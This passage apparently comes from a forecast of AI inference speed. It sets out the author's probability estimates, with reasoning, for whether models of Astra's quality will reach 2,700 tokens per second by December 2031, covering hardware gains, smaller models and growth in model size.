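The probabilities below are the author's own estimates. They are based on the calculations but also allow for slower progress in later years, faster research, shortages and suppliers' choices. "As written" refers to the full forecast question, including its quality tests and price limit.

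| Version of the question | Speed needed in December 2031 | Calculated rise | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written: Astra's quality, any service within the price limit | 2,700 tokens per second | 68 to 380 times | 85% |
| Astra's quality, standard tier on graphics chips | 2,700 | 27 times | 25% |
| Astra's quality, fast tier compared with fast tier | 37,500 | 27 times | 15% |
| Best model of each date, standard tier in 2026 and fastest tier in 2031, at any price | 2,700 | 49 times | 50% |
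| Best model of each date, standard tier at both dates | 2,700 | 3.5 times | 2% |

The forecast as written is likely to come true because the target can be reached in several independent ways. Sol's fast tier needs only a 3.6-fold gain, and Cerebras aims to exceed that in 2027. A smaller model could also reach the target without new hardware. The CS-4 already runs gpt-oss-120b at more than 4,400 tokens per second, so a model of that size would be fast enough if it matched Astra's scores. The remaining 15% accounts for the possibility that the price exceeds the limit, fast machines stay scarce for a long time, or small models cannot do the agent tasks in the tests.

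For standard tiers on graphics chips, the calculated chance was 30%. The past test and the lower estimate from counting software separately are reasons to lower that figure, while faster research is a reason to raise it. A fifty-fold rise in the speed of fast tiers would require similar progress, but fixed delays make up more of the time on those machines, and perhaps few customers would pay for 37,500 tokens per second.

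The estimate for the best model of each date at its fastest tier depends mainly on how large leading models become. If they stay close to Sol's size, Cerebras's past rate of improvement would be enough to reach 2,700 tokens per second. If they grow tenfold and the square-root rule holds on machines like Cerebras's, they would run at about a third of the speed they would have reached without that growth.
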